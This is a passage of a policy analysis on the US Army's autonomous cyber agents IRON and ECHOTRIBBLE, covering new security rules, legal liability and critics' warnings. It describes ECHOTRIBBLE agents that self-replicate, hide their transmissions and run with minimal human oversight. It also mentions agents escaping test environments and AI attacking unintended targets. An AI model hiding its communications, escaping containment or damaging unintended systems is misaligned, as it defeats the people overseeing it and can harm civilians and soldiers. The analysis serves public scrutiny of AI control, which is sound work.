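Congress has started to write rules for securing military AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy on protecting its AI systems. The policy must address prompt injection, tampering with models, data leaks and attacks through suppliers, and provide for continuous monitoring. It would therefore cover several ways an attacker could hijack IRON.

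The act also calls for a security framework for companies that supply AI to the department. Griffin's vendors might not have to follow it automatically. If their agreement is an "other transaction", many standard procurement clauses apply only if the Army negotiates them into it. Another provision bans DeepSeek's models and targets other AI from China, so the Army may be unable to use Qwen3.5 9B, the small Chinese model that performed well in the triage study by Tsegai and colleagues.

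In June 2026 Trump also issued a cybersecurity policy for national security systems, which handle classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. The policy re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security standards for these systems, according to a news item published with Collins (2026), in *From Agentic AI to Next-Gen Air Defense*. The Army's secret network is one of these systems, so the committee's standards would apply to IRON there. Some ordinary office systems fall outside the definition, so IRON could face different requirements on those.

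The most detailed new document is the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 15 July. It covers cyber weapons and requires tests before operational use, so that commanders have a "consistent measurable degree of confidence" that a capability works as designed. In an emergency, a combatant commander may waive some, but not all, of the test requirements. The head of US Cyber Command must approve the waiver if the capability is for use under that command's authority.

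It is unclear whether this instruction covers IRON. It may, because isolating a computer is an effect in cyberspace in the ordinary sense of the words, and the instruction lets testers adjust their work for "blue space", the military's term for friendly networks. But the department may classify IRON as a security tool and test it under other rules. If the instruction applies, it would give the Army a formal reason to measure IRON's mistakes before relying on it. None of the pilot's publicly known requirements clearly does that.

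### Who answers for a harmful action?

Officials have not explained who would be responsible if IRON isolated a server during a battle, a unit lost its communications, and soldiers were hurt as a result. Eubank came closest in August, when he said that people were responsible for all risk and that ARCYBER had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop. An agent can't be held legally responsible, because nobody can court-martial or sue it, so giving it a decision only changes which person's earlier choice is scrutinized.

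The commander would probably be held responsible first. Military law punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect, so an officer who left IRON running after repeated warnings that it was isolating healthy servers could face a court-martial. Punishment would be unlikely for an honest mistake if the officer had set a cautious threshold, tested it and kept someone watching, though the officer might still lose the command.

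The authorising official is accountable for accepting the system's risk. That official would be in trouble for letting IRON connect despite knowing that its kill switch didn't work, but much less so for a setting that ARCYBER changed later. If an ARCYBER official lowered a threshold in wartime, both officials could therefore escape responsibility, since the authorising official approved the system before the change and the ARCYBER official could point to that approval.

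AWS, WWT and Crogl would be liable mainly under their agreements, whose terms are not public. The Army could demand repairs, refuse to pay or end the work. An injured soldier would find it harder to get compensation, because under *Feres v. United States* (1950) soldiers generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. They can sue a manufacturer, but *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects a contractor that followed reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and disclosed the dangers it knew about. That defence might be weaker for IRON, because the Army specified what the system must do and let companies propose how to do it. The disclosure requirement also gives vendors a good reason to tell the Army about known failures in writing.

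In practice, responsibility would depend heavily on whether the logs show that an officer lowered a threshold, a vendor replaced a model without telling anyone, or an intruder planted false evidence. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues argue in *The Cyber Defense Review* that the problems of autonomy in cyberspace reinforce one another, but that efforts to address them proceed largely in parallel. The Army could avoid some of this difficulty by naming one person who must approve any increase in IRON's freedom, and giving that person access to the test results and the power to reverse the change.

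### ECHOTRIBBLE and its critics

ECHOTRIBBLE, ARCYBER's mainly offensive project, falls under different legal rules. Biddle reported that its agents would find a target in an adversary's network and "neutralize" it, which could mean disabling or deleting it.

| | IRON | ECHOTRIBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | The Army's own network | Mainly adversaries' networks |
| How it acts | Sends commands to existing security tools | Moves between devices and makes copies of itself |
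| What it reports | A ticket for every action | As little as possible, in hidden transmissions |
| Human control | Thresholds, policies, a kill switch and an undo function | Preset triggers, with "minimal human oversight" |

The project is at an early stage. Stanciuc reported that, according to public slides from June, a prototype was planned for about 23 November. But ARCYBER chose a bid only in October and had not yet awarded the contract, so that date has probably slipped. Pearl (2026) wrote in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* that it was unclear whether the Army had any working tools from the project yet.

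David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that it was "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats, and pointed out that AI systems had already attacked unintended targets. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, worried that an adversary may control its attacks from a hacked American water utility, which the agent could take down on its way to the target. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the military, said that current AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea.

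ARCYBER did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage, Bot Mutiny reported. The closest thing to an answer came in April, before the controversy, when Novotny, US Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that existing military rules already governed the risk of hitting civilian infrastructure. He said the military would know about hospitals and schools before training a model to hack a country, and would make sure that the model was "doing what we say". That answer is reasonable for known sites but less convincing for Anderson's example, because the hacked utility may be unknown until the agent reaches it.

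Anderson's warning mostly doesn't apply to IRON, which doesn't need to cross other people's networks to reach a target and can act only where the Army has installed suitable tools. A bad firewall block could still cut soldiers off from a civilian service, but it wouldn't damage the service itself. IRON is also easier to stop than an agent that hides its communications.

Krueger's warning partly applies to IRON. Agents have escaped from closed test environments, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a rule that IRON must stay on the Army's network isn't enough without technical limits that IRON can't change. Marcellino's warning applies almost fully. Even if IRON is right about an intruder, and isolating the suspicious server is legal and within its permissions, doing so could still be a terrible idea because a unit under fire is using that server to call for help.
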